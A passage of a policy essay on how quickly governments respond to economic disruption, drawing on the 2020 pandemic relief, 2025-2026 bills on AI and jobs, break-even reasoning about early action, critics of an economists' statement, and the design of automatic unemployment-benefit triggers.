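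So war did at least as much as economic change to bring about the modern income tax, and the Depression did the same for American social insurance. This fits the theory that governments make big changes in emergencies and few in between, rather than the theory that they are simply slow. Weinzierl's list also can't give an average delay, because it contains only reforms that eventually happened and were chosen for their importance.

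Countries that adopt an institution late can copy earlier adopters. Most rich countries that needed more revenue from consumption could now raise the rate of a tax they already collect, which is one reason Weinzierl worries less than Korinek and Lockwood do. Building a new institution from nothing takes longer. President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, during the Depression, but the last states began paying unemployment benefits only in 1939, and the first monthly pension went out in January 1940.

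### The spring of 2020

The best evidence against the premise that institutions adapt slowly is the response to Covid-19. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. Over the next two weeks, the number of Americans filing for unemployment benefits in a week rose from under 300,000 to over 3 million. By the end of those two weeks, the US, a country known for political deadlock, had recognised the problem and enacted the CARES Act, a package worth about $2.2 trillion that the Senate passed by 96 votes to 0.

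Some of the money arrived almost as fast. The tax authority was able to begin paying $1,200 per adult in mid-April because it already had bank details for millions of households. It had no such records for people too poor to file a tax return, and in September it was still writing to about 9 million people who might have missed the payment. It also sent more than a million payments to dead people.

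Unemployment benefits went much worse. Lawmakers had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but the states run the system, many of them on decades-old software. The Labor Department warned that the states would need months to calculate a separate supplement for each worker. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit.

This was far from accurate for anyone who wasn't average. Suppose a state normally replaced half of a worker's wage, up to a maximum of $500 a week:

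| Weekly wage before | State benefit | With the $600 supplement | Share of old wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 | 170% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 110% |
| $2,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 55% |

Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020) that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in unemployment benefits than they had lost in wages, and that the median worker could receive 145 percent of their old wage.

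Many payments also came late. In June 2020, only about half of first payments arrived within three weeks, compared with the federal standard of 87 percent. Congress had created a separate benefit for the self-employed, which states had to build from scratch, and some still weren't paying it by mid-May. At first, applicants could certify their own eligibility, which made fraud easy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of the total, was lost to fraud.

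Loans to small businesses had a similar history. David Autor and colleagues found in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) that the programme reached nearly every small firm within two months, but that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. They blame this poor targeting on the lack of administrative systems that could distinguish struggling firms from healthy ones.

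Britain had such a system for wages, though it was not designed for a pandemic. Since 2013, most employers had reported each worker's pay to the tax authority every payday. The government announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it to claims on 20 April, paying 80 percent of each furloughed worker's usual wage up to £2,500 a month. British officials could do in a month what American officials said would take several, largely because of the payroll system. The comparison is a little unfair, because paying employers is easier than dealing with millions of individual applicants. The tax authority puts fraud and error in the furlough scheme at around 5 percent. The scheme for the self-employed excluded people who had started too recently to have filed a tax return.

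Despite these problems, the American response helped families. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts taxes and benefits, poverty fell from almost 12 percent in 2019 to about 9 percent in 2020. Crude help in April was worth more to most families than precise help in October would have been. The 2020 response shows that legislatures are not always slow. It supports a narrower form of the premise, which is that a government can pass a major law in two weeks but can carry out only what its existing systems can handle.

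### What governments have done since 2025

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes AI's effect on jobs as barely on the federal agenda until 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and then as an "ideas soup" with no plan. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly addressed the effects on jobs. The bills mostly concern better data and training, and GovAI doubts that their grants, pilots and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came fast.

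One of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, has sponsors from both parties. It would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The amounts listed for the bill's four parts in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* total $53.5 million over five years. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025, and seven months later he was still urging colleagues at a hearing to support it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

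The later bills are bolder. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. As Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the money would pay for work in housing, infrastructure and care if AI caused mass unemployment. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers and their communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). That month, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Department of AI in a bill to ban superintelligence.

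Senator Ron Wyden, who had negotiated the $600 supplement in 2020, followed on 23 October with a bill on unemployment insurance. It would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Unemployment was about 4.3 percent in July, so nearly 7 million more people would have to be out of work before the 52 weeks applied. Such a rule would at least mean that Congress didn't have to agree again in a crisis.

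None of these bills has become law. In mid-September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House left anyway. It would not return until after the November elections, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026).

American states have moved faster, though mostly on disclosure. In January 2025, New York's governor asked for a question about AI on the state's mass-layoff form. Officials only had to add a checkbox, and it was in use by March. No business ticked it in the first year. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) suggests that either AI caused no mass layoffs in the state or firms weren't admitting that it had.

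California's governor signed two stronger laws on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. If AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, employers must also say so in the required advance notice. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

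| | Enacted or in operation | Proposed, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No law on AI and jobs among those above | Research hub and surveys (December 2025); token tax and public jobs (August 2026); workers' trust fund and Department of AI (September 2026); longer unemployment benefits (October 2026) |
| California | Human check on dismissals, and disclosure of AI layoffs (September 2026) | |
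| New York | AI question on layoff notices (March 2025) | Annual employer reports on AI and jobs: passed in June 2026, still unsigned in late August |
| Connecticut | Layoff disclosure and a study of AI's effect on the workforce (May 2026) | |
| New Jersey | | 90 days' notice of AI layoffs and 26 extra weeks of benefits |

Of the state bills in the table, only New Jersey's would pay displaced workers directly. States have also considered penalising firms that replace people. Mississippi proposed a tax of up to $10,000 for each job, but neither that proposal nor a similar one in New York got far in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. New York's governor has announced a FutureWorks Commission of business leaders, unions and policy experts to recommend ways to protect workers.

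In January 2026, Britain announced a government unit on AI and the future of work, along with a large expansion of free AI training. The unit does research and advises ministers but doesn't pay benefits.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act governs how companies build and use AI systems, including those that select job applicants. *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition* (Coakley, 2026) calls for a separate programme for workers, with its own line in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Even if governments agreed to this now, the new budget couldn't pay anyone before 2028. The EU's existing fund for displaced workers has covered layoffs due to automation since 2021, but normally only when at least 200 people lose their jobs.

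In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and similar applications by 2027. It also told officials to assess the risks to employment and favour innovation that creates jobs. Platformer reported that in July 2026, for the first time since the 1990s, the government declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years. That could reflect worry about AI, but China's working-age population is also shrinking.

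### Slow, or waiting for a reason?

Governments may have done little because there has been little to respond to. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told the July Senate hearing that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss", and the national figures are consistent with this. A legislature that waits for evidence of harm may still be able to act once that evidence appears. Brookings cites the political scientist John Kingdon, who found that a bad condition becomes a "problem" in politics only when enough people believe it must change.

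The record since 2025 can't show whether government is slow or patient, because either kind would by now have produced studies, disclosure rules and many bills. Cases in which the harm was already visible are more useful, though response times varied widely. Congress acted in two weeks in 2020. Parliament watched the weavers struggle for more than thirty years, and Congress made its largest expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance since the 1970s only in 2009, after many factory workers had already lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

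Institutions seem to have responded faster to the pandemic because it hit nearly everyone within a month and nobody could blame the people who lost their jobs. Weavers and factory workers lost ground over many years, in particular towns, while much of the country prospered. If AI put 5 percent of Americans out of work in one spring, Congress would probably pass legislation by summer. A long decline in junior hiring, with low overall unemployment, looks more like the weavers' case.

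After the unemployment system failed in 2020, Congress provided $2 billion for repairs in 2021, then took back half in 2023, when the emergency was over. Waiting for visible harm can't explain this either, because everyone had just seen the system fail. This is the best support for the premise that institutions adapt slowly, and it concerns administration more than lawmaking. Wage insurance, for example, would require officials to know each person's old and new wages, but in 2020 many states couldn't adjust a payment even to the old wage.

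## Acting before the evidence is in

The case for acting early assumes that late help is considerably worse than early help, which makes slow institutions a bigger problem. Korinek puts this most strongly in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, where he warns that anyone who waits for certainty will arrive too late. Hardly anyone wants to wait that long. Even John Cochrane, the statement's harshest critic, would have governments respond once AI's effects on jobs appear, which takes much less evidence. The dispute is about how much a government needs to know before it acts, and that depends on what it plans to do.

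### Why go early?

Ioana Marinescu gives two reasons for making policy now. The political process is slow, so a programme that Congress starts to discuss only after layoffs may come too late for the people laid off. Insurance also has to exist before the loss, because part of its purpose is to let workers feel secure whatever happens. She wants any early policy to be flexible, since nobody knows which jobs AI will affect or how.

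Her first reason depends on programmes taking a long time to build, but her second would hold even if a government could build them in a month. A secretary who knows she would get help if she lost her job can take out a mortgage with less fear, even if she never loses it. Sharing a risk is also easier before anyone knows who will suffer. Today a nurse and a translator both have some reason to pay for insurance against losing work to AI. Once translators are losing work and nurses aren't, the nurse has much less reason to do so.

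People often state the advantage of early help more confidently than the evidence allows. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) asserts that support works better before displacement than after an employer has filed a layoff notice, but it studies which occupations are at risk, not how well support works. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) warns that governments reacting late could commit billions to programmes for skills that AI has displaced. An early programme built on a wrong forecast could waste the money just as easily. The best evidence for acting early is still the contrast between Britain's furlough scheme and American unemployment benefits in 2020.

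### The break-even probability

Suppose preparing costs 10 units and saves 200 if fast change comes. If *p* is the probability of fast change, the expected saving is 200*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 5 percent. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost to the saving.

Now suppose that preparing also does damage worth 40 if fast change doesn't come, perhaps because a rule written for an emergency keeps useful products off the market. The expected gain is then

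200*p* − 10 − 40(1 − *p*) = 240*p* − 50

which is positive only when *p* is above 50/240, or about 21 percent. Someone who gives the premises of power, size and speed even odds in turn, and so puts all three together at one in eight, should support the harmless kind of preparation and oppose the damaging kind.

The two sides barely dispute the cost of 10, at least for modest measures. For example, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would cost about 33 cents per American worker over five years.

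They do dispute the probability, though less than one might expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those answers are old by now, and AI could cause problems without full automation. Acemoglu, who is sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. If whole occupations disappeared evenly over those ten years, retirement would absorb a quarter of the loss. The other 7.5 percent of the workforce, or 12 million Americans, would have to change occupations in mid-career.

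The saving of 200 is more controversial, because it measures how much better off people are with preparation than without it. Cochrane would estimate a much smaller saving because he thinks governments can react as problems arise.

The critics worry most about the damage from intervention. Cochrane gives no figure, but his examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he thinks governments held back for a generation out of vague fears. If the damage is 400 instead of 40, the break-even probability rises to 68 percent. The formula may also favor intervention too much, because it counts damage only when fast change doesn't come. A rule that slows AI could do the most harm if AI turns out to be as useful as the signatories hope. If that harm cut the saving from 200 to 100, with the other damage still at 40, the break-even probability would be 36 percent.

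These calculations, however, treat every dollar of loss alike. Most people would suffer more from losing half their income once than from losing a twentieth of it ten times, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Accounting for this lowers the probability at which preparing is worthwhile, by an amount that depends on how severe the losses are and who bears them.

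### What waiting is worth

A government can also wait, learn more and then decide. Environmental economists have long studied this choice because acting too early and acting too late are both hard to undo. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) treats both the costs of a regulation and the benefits of avoiding damage as sunk. In a simple climate example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

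For AI, suppose that noticing the problem, passing a law and building the programme take four years. American unemployment insurance took at least that long in the 1930s. If the disruption is spread evenly over ten years, 60% of the losses are still to come when help arrives, so late preparation saves 120 instead of 200. But a government that waits spends the 10 only if it turns out to need the programme, and it avoids the damage.

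With a 30 percent probability of the change, harmless preparation is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 if the government acts now and 0.3 × (120 − 10) = 33 if it waits, so it should act now. But if the preparation does damage worth 40 when the change doesn't come, acting now is worth only 50 − 0.7 × 40 = 22 and waiting is still worth 33, so the government should wait, even though the forecast is the same.

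The next table gives the probability above which acting now beats waiting. For simplicity, early preparation saves 200 however long the disruption takes.

| Disruption spread over | Saving from late preparation | Act now if harmless, above | Act now if damaging, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40 | 6% | 24% |
| 10 years | 120 | 11% | 38% |
| 30 years | 173 | 27% | 65% |

So the case for acting early depends heavily on the assumption that change will be fast. DeLong, who thinks a technological upheaval normally takes 30 years, can reasonably be in less of a hurry than Korinek even if they agree about everything else.

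The table favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the government will know the truth by the end of the wait. For the damaging measure in the ten-year case, a government that had learned nothing would lose 2 on average by preparing late, so it would do nothing and gain nothing. Waiting then beats acting now only if the chance of learning the truth is better than two in three (22 divided by 33). That is a lot to expect, given that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects evidence about jobs to emerge gradually and says this makes policy hard to time. More than three years of payroll data after ChatGPT's release haven't settled whether AI caused the shortage of first jobs.

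The best pace of adoption also depends on whether society can learn about AI's harms without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Joshua Gans accepts their logic but disputes their assumption that society can discover the harms without using the technology. He thinks this is unlikely for many harms, including the replacement of workers, which people can assess only by watching AI in real use. If he is right, slowing AI would delay the evidence as well as the benefits, so society should adopt it sooner. His argument is weaker if society can neither reverse adoption nor repair the harm.

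Gans has a good argument against slowing AI down, but it isn't an argument against insurance. If society learns how AI affects jobs by letting firms try it, everyone benefits from what is learned, but the workers who lose their jobs bear the losses. A 58-year-old secretary who loses her job to a program may not be able to resume her career, even if the firm later stops using the program because it doesn't work.

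### What the critics object to

Noah Smith objects that signing the statement means endorsing policies it doesn't name. In the essay that DeLong republished, he predicts that the organisers may later publish specific proposals, and that the public will associate everyone who signed the first text with them. He had some reason to worry, since Acemoglu has said that he helped to revise the statement and could not have signed the original version. Smith, who thinks steering AI is a bad idea, guesses that the words about it came from Acemoglu.

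The organisers had already published plenty of specifics in the Digitalist Papers, but those essays recommend different things, so a signatory still couldn't tell which of them the statement was meant to support.

Smith also thinks that doing nothing about jobs may be right, though he wants action on the security threat from AI. He sees so little harm to jobs that he thinks today's AI may already complement workers well, in which case a large intervention could leave them worse off. This is a reasonable argument against redesigning AI now, but a weak one against a programme that pays out only if jobs disappear, because such a programme would cost very little if he is right.

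DeLong argues for "Thought first. Rough consensus second. Action third." He finds the phrase "act now to understand" self-contradictory and suspects that the deliberately vague text is meant to recruit people for one faction's agenda, though he can't tell which faction. He still might have signed it if asked. He says economists should think about how far AI will cut the price of a product, how much more of it people will then buy, how much labour each unit will still need, and whether current workers or people hoping to enter the trade deserve special concern. Economists could start answering these questions now for translation or bookkeeping.

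But his order has worked poorly in the case he worries about most. By the time Parliament's inquiries into the handloom weavers had produced something like a consensus, most of the weavers had left the trade.

McAfee objects to "upstream governance", his term for building new rules and institutions before anyone knows AI's effects. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he argues that the effects may be mild, that existing institutions may cope with them, and that some of the new measures may be bad ideas. He cites the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments and wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been wise. Yet his own version of the statement also says "must act now". He would act to understand AI's economics and "to build the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". He doesn't say what those capabilities are, so Smith could refuse to sign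 his version for the same reason. One reader replied that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade, so it could hardly be trusted to respond quickly to AI.

Cochrane's objection is the most fundamental. He expects AI to be one of the defining technologies of the age, but he doesn't want governments to direct it. According to Axios, he wrote on X that "preemptive dirigisme", meaning state direction of the economy in advance, is killing technology in Europe. In "Just Relax", an earlier essay for the Digitalist Papers, he argued against Acemoglu's call for urgent attention to disruption. The essay's conclusion appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*.

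He gives his reasons in the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*. He argues that economists who want to regulate something should first identify a market failure, then show that a rule could fix it, and finally consider how the rule might fail. He thinks the signatories skipped all three steps. He also warns that laws against dismissing workers would be especially harmful in a period of upheaval, because firms are reluctant to hire people they can't easily fire, and displaced workers need new jobs.

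The warning about dismissal laws is sound, but economists can name market failures that fit this case. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. Private insurers sell almost no cover against the collapse of an occupation, partly because the people most at risk would be the most eager to buy it and many could claim at once. Cochrane did agree with his host that early action worked in one case, when the American government ordered vaccines during the pandemic before anyone knew whether they would work.

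### Do AI companies gain from alarm?

Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Cochrane suggests two motives for the companies. They need investors, so they benefit if people believe AI will be incredibly powerful. They have also spent enormous sums on models that rivals can soon match, so they might welcome rules that keep competitors out.

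The political scientist Dave Karpf argues in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* that the AI industry depends on a steady supply of stories about an imminent revolution, and that open letters provide them. He thinks the text has almost no substance, and that its publicity value comes from combining an urgent title with a list of Nobel laureates, several of them sceptics.

The timing doesn't fit this theory very well. Days before the statement came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were playing down their own warnings about jobs, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Acemoglu is also unlikely to be promoting the industry, since he thinks it is building the wrong kind of AI. But a letter can help companies even if its signatories didn't intend it to.

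The suspicion matters more for some measures than for others. A costly licence for new AI models could protect the companies that can afford it. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* points to the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration. Better computers for unemployment offices, by contrast, would not keep new AI companies out of the market.

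### Three kinds of early action

Readers have interpreted the three-paragraph statement very differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, presents it as a demand for better information. Karpf calls it a request for research funding. Henderson, in *This is something*, agrees with its first two points but thinks the word "steer" sounds a lot like government control. All three can find support in the statement's last sentence, which combines understanding AI, building institutions and steering the technology.

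Governments can act early in three ways. They can learn more, by improving surveys or getting data from companies. They can set up measures that stay unused until they are needed, such as a benefit system or a law that takes effect only in a crisis. Or they can intervene in the technology now, with licences, a moratorium on data centres or incentives for one kind of AI over another.

| | Learning | Idle capacity | Intervening in AI now |
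|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | In favour | In favour, but names no programme | Against |
| DeLong | Wants thought first | After rough consensus | Wants to know who would steer, and where |
| Smith | No stated objection | Doesn't discuss it separately | Against |
| Cochrane | Sees no need for a special effort | Would react as problems arise | Against |

Most of the criticism concerns intervening in AI now, which also accounts for most of the damage in the break-even calculation. A survey question can't keep a useful product off the market, and a dormant benefit programme is unlikely to. The threshold for these measures is close to 5 percent, or close to 11 percent if waiting is an option and the change takes ten years. For intervention, it starts at 21 percent and could be far higher. It is therefore consistent to agree with Cochrane about licences and with Marinescu about insurance.

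Cochrane is the exception, because he doubts the value of all three. He says economists are already producing an enormous number of AI papers with little basis in reality. That may be true, but the data behind the papers are still poor, and more modeling can't replace survey data that nobody has collected. His preference for reacting as problems arise also depends on offices that can pay people quickly, which many American states lacked in 2020.

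Sarma and colleagues seem to agree with him in part. They recommend that safety measures follow what AI can do, while workforce adjustments can follow observed effects such as displacement. But a benefit can respond to displacement only if the system that pays it already exists. They also want agencies to make contingency plans in advance, much as defence planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely.

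Some proposals belong to more than one kind. An executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, calls for a review of early warning signs in the labour market, which is a form of learning. According to the podcast, it also promotes worker-owned firms and subsidised jobs, which Cochrane calls old answers in search of a new question. Representative Casar's tax on AI tokens would raise money for public jobs in a crisis, but if the government collected it before a crisis, AI would also become more expensive today.

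### What makes an early measure robust

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) borrows Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of "no regret" policies, whose value doesn't depend on a particular forecast being right. Their examples include technical expertise in government, early warning systems and stronger protection for workers. Cochrane would strongly object to the last of these if it made firing people expensive, so calling a policy "no regret" isn't enough to show that it is robust. A robust policy should be easy to reverse, inexpensive when it isn't needed, and useful whether change is slow or fast.

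Retraining programmes for a fixed list of occupations are not very useful, because they depend on a forecast of which skills will last. Faster and more accurate unemployment benefits are more useful, because every recession puts people out of work. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for difficult scenarios often produce tools that also work in easier ones.

Reversibility is harder to judge. A moratorium on data centres looks reversible, since a legislature can lift it, but by then the companies may have built elsewhere. An expiry date helps, because supporters then have to make the case for a measure again when there is more evidence. But a programme for AI that is easy to end could lapse after a few quiet years, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did, just before people needed it. An unnecessary rule does more damage than an unnecessary database, so governments should probably make rules about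 the technology easy to repeal and administrative systems harder to dismantle.

A programme that costs almost nothing while idle may also not work when it starts, because staff leave, software ages and records go out of date. Britain avoided this problem with its payroll reporting system, which employers use every payday for ordinary taxes. An American equivalent would raise questions about privacy and about how to divide the work between Washington and the states, but it would speed up benefits in the next recession even if AI never displaced anyone.

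## Measurement and automatic triggers

A benefit system that stays idle until people need it also has to start on time. Lawmakers can arrange this with an automatic trigger, a rule that starts or enlarges a programme when a published statistic crosses a set level. A trigger for AI would need a statistic that changes when machines displace workers and otherwise stays fairly steady, and the American government doesn't have such a statistic yet.

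### What governments can't see

Even the measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau switched from asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services to asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The new wording would have triggered a law that released money once 15 percent of firms reported using AI.

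Firms that answer yes also vary widely in how much they use AI. A law firm where one partner drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its contract reviews. Other firms answer no because they don't realise that their software contains AI. The share of firms using AI also understates how many people work alongside it, because large firms adopt it first. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the American Economic Association's statistics committee, reports that 4.8 percent of American businesses used AI in 2021, compared with 44.2 percent of those with at least 25,000 employees.

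Finding out why a job disappeared is harder still. Suppose an insurer starts using AI to process claims, then closes an office, replaces its other software and loses a big customer. A year later it employs 40 fewer people, and its managers may not know how many of those jobs AI replaced. Goldschlag expects this kind of question to get harder to answer as firms use AI for longer. More than 95 percent of firms have told the Census Bureau that AI didn't change their employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Some firms may have overlooked trainees they would have hired if they weren't using AI.

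### What GDP leaves out

National accounts also miss part of the value that AI adds. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, a paper for the NBER conference, estimate that only a few percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it in 2025. The accounts include their subscriptions but show no household consumption for those who use it for free.

When firms buy AI, statisticians usually lump it together with other software, so they can't tell which industries use it. Better tables of what industries buy from each other would still miss changes in how people work. In Coyle and Poquiz's comparison with steam, such tables would have shown Britain buying more engines and producing more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Measuring that required counting factories and urban textile workers.

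Output statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians often measure a hospital's output by its costs or revenue, so if AI makes diagnoses more accurate at the same cost, recorded output doesn't change. Recorded output can even fall when people are better off. A patient who gets good advice from a free chatbot instead of paying $100 for a consultation lowers recorded spending by $100, at least until she spends the money on something else.

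The two economists suggest several remedies:

- Statisticians could value free services at what they cost to provide, at the price of the paid version, or by experiments that ask people what they would accept to give them up.
- They could collect records of which AI services firms buy, and use performance tests and customer ratings to adjust prices for quality.
- Labour force surveys could ask which tasks people do, how long each takes and what technology they use.
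- Technology companies could share data with statistical agencies under rules that protect privacy.

Corrado (2025) proposes adding statistics by business function in *Review of "Making AI Count"*. These would show changes in a function such as accounting across every industry at once.

Quality adjustment looks the least promising of these, because a model that scores twice as high on a test isn't worth twice as much to its users. The questions about tasks would be the most useful for preparing for job losses, since the answers could show AI taking over parts of an occupation before employers cut jobs in it.

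The gaps in GDP matter less for detecting whether AI is replacing workers, because statisticians still record a firm's sales and hours of work when it replaces a clerk with AI. The modest productivity growth of 2026 therefore remains reasonable evidence against large-scale replacement, though it is a poor measure of how much people gain from AI.

### The sources that exist

| American source | Frequency and delay | Coverage | Main weakness |
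|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks, less than a month late | 1.2 million firms, of which 10–15% respond | Few regular questions about AI, and noisy results for small groups |
| Annual Business Survey | Yearly, with AI questions only in some years; about two years late | 300,000 to 850,000 firms | Out of date when published |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly, a few weeks late | About 65,000 households | No questions about AI, and too small for narrow groups |
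| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly, published the next spring | Employees outside farming | No questions about AI, and too infrequent to catch sudden changes |
| Payroll records from ADP | Monthly | One in six workers | Covers one company's clients, and such data over-represent larger, more digital firms |
| Layoff notices | Usually 60 days before a large layoff | Mostly employers with at least 100 workers | Omit small cuts and cancelled vacancies |
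| AI companies' usage data | When the company chooses | One company's users | Show tasks, not jobs |

The Anthropic Economic Index belongs in the last row. It uses records of what people do with Claude to track AI use by occupation and industry. But a conversation about a lease could come from a lawyer or a tenant, so growing use of Claude for legal work could mean fewer jobs for paralegals or more tenants getting free advice. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its *Economic Policy Framework* that one company's data is incomplete, and it wants governments to require reports from all AI laboratories, itself included. Those reports would cover more AI use, but they still wouldn't show whether a user was a lawyer or a tenant.

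Outsiders often can't check private data. In February 2025, the AEA summary cited a study reporting that AI had helped scientists at an unnamed firm discover 44 percent more materials. Three months later, MIT, where the study's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

### Asking employers why they cut jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, one of the six bills GovAI counted, would require large companies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The count of unfilled vacancies may matter most, because the clearest sign of trouble so far is a fall in junior hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

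Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. One who fears a boycott, or a tax on each job replaced, has reason to blame the economy instead. These incentives can shift with the stock market or public opinion, so even a trend in the answers would be hard to trust. No firm in New York ticked the AI box in the first year it was available, which suggests that a regulator may learn little by asking.

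It would be better to ask firms for facts already in their records, such as the number of employees in each occupation, vacancies and spending on AI. Anthropic similarly recommends relying on what governments can observe directly, such as how intensively firms use AI. Economists could then compare firms that use a lot of AI with similar firms that don't. Nobody would have to guess at a motive, though economists would still struggle to separate AI's effect from other differences between the firms.

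### How an existing trigger works

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, lets workers get another 13 or 20 weeks when either of two statistics shows that unemployment in their state is high.

The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. Extended Benefits start when the rate reaches 5 percent and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States may add a second threshold that starts them at 6 percent regardless of that average.

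The total unemployment rate is the familiar rate from household surveys, averaged over three months. States can choose whether to use it as a trigger. In those that do, workers can get 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the rate reaches 6.5 percent and 20 when it reaches 8 percent, as long as the rate is also at least 110 percent of its level in either of the previous two years.

These comparisons with the past, known as look-back rules, restrict the programme to places where unemployment has recently risen. They also end it when unemployment stays high. If a state's rate stayed at 10 percent for three years, it would be only 100 percent of its earlier level, and the survey trigger would switch off even though unemployment had not fallen.

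The programme started late in the recession that began in December 2007. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment took ten months to reach 6.5 percent. Many states also relied only on the insured-rate trigger, which is harder to meet. According to Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, Congress had the federal government pay nearly all of the programme's cost from 2009, instead of the usual half, and 26 states and the District of Columbia then adopted the survey trigger. Their adoption of it accounted for more than two-thirds of all first payments between 2008 and 2012. Congress also let states look back three years instead of two. Even so, California's extra benefits ended in May 2012 with unemployment at 10.9 percent, and nearly 100,000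 people lost them.

In 2020 the trigger turned Extended Benefits on quickly but turned them off too soon. Every state except South Dakota had Extended Benefits at some point that year. But the insured unemployment rate counts only people on regular benefits, so workers who used up their 26 weeks and moved to extra benefits were no longer counted. In Minnesota the rate fell to 4.80 percent in December, just below the threshold. Bell, Hedin and colleagues calculate in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* that it would have been 7.41 percent with those workers included. They found the same fault in 33 states and territories, though Congress's emergency programmes later covered some of the people affected.

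This did not surprise specialists. Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, had concluded fifteen years earlier that the triggers didn't work and that minor adjustments were unlikely to fix them.

### Choosing a trigger for AI

AI companies have also proposed triggers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand once disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but doesn't specify them. Anthropic would rely mainly on the unemployment rate, with one set of measures for about 5 percent and a stronger set for about 10 percent. It would also watch wages, underemployment, workforce participation and labour's share of income.

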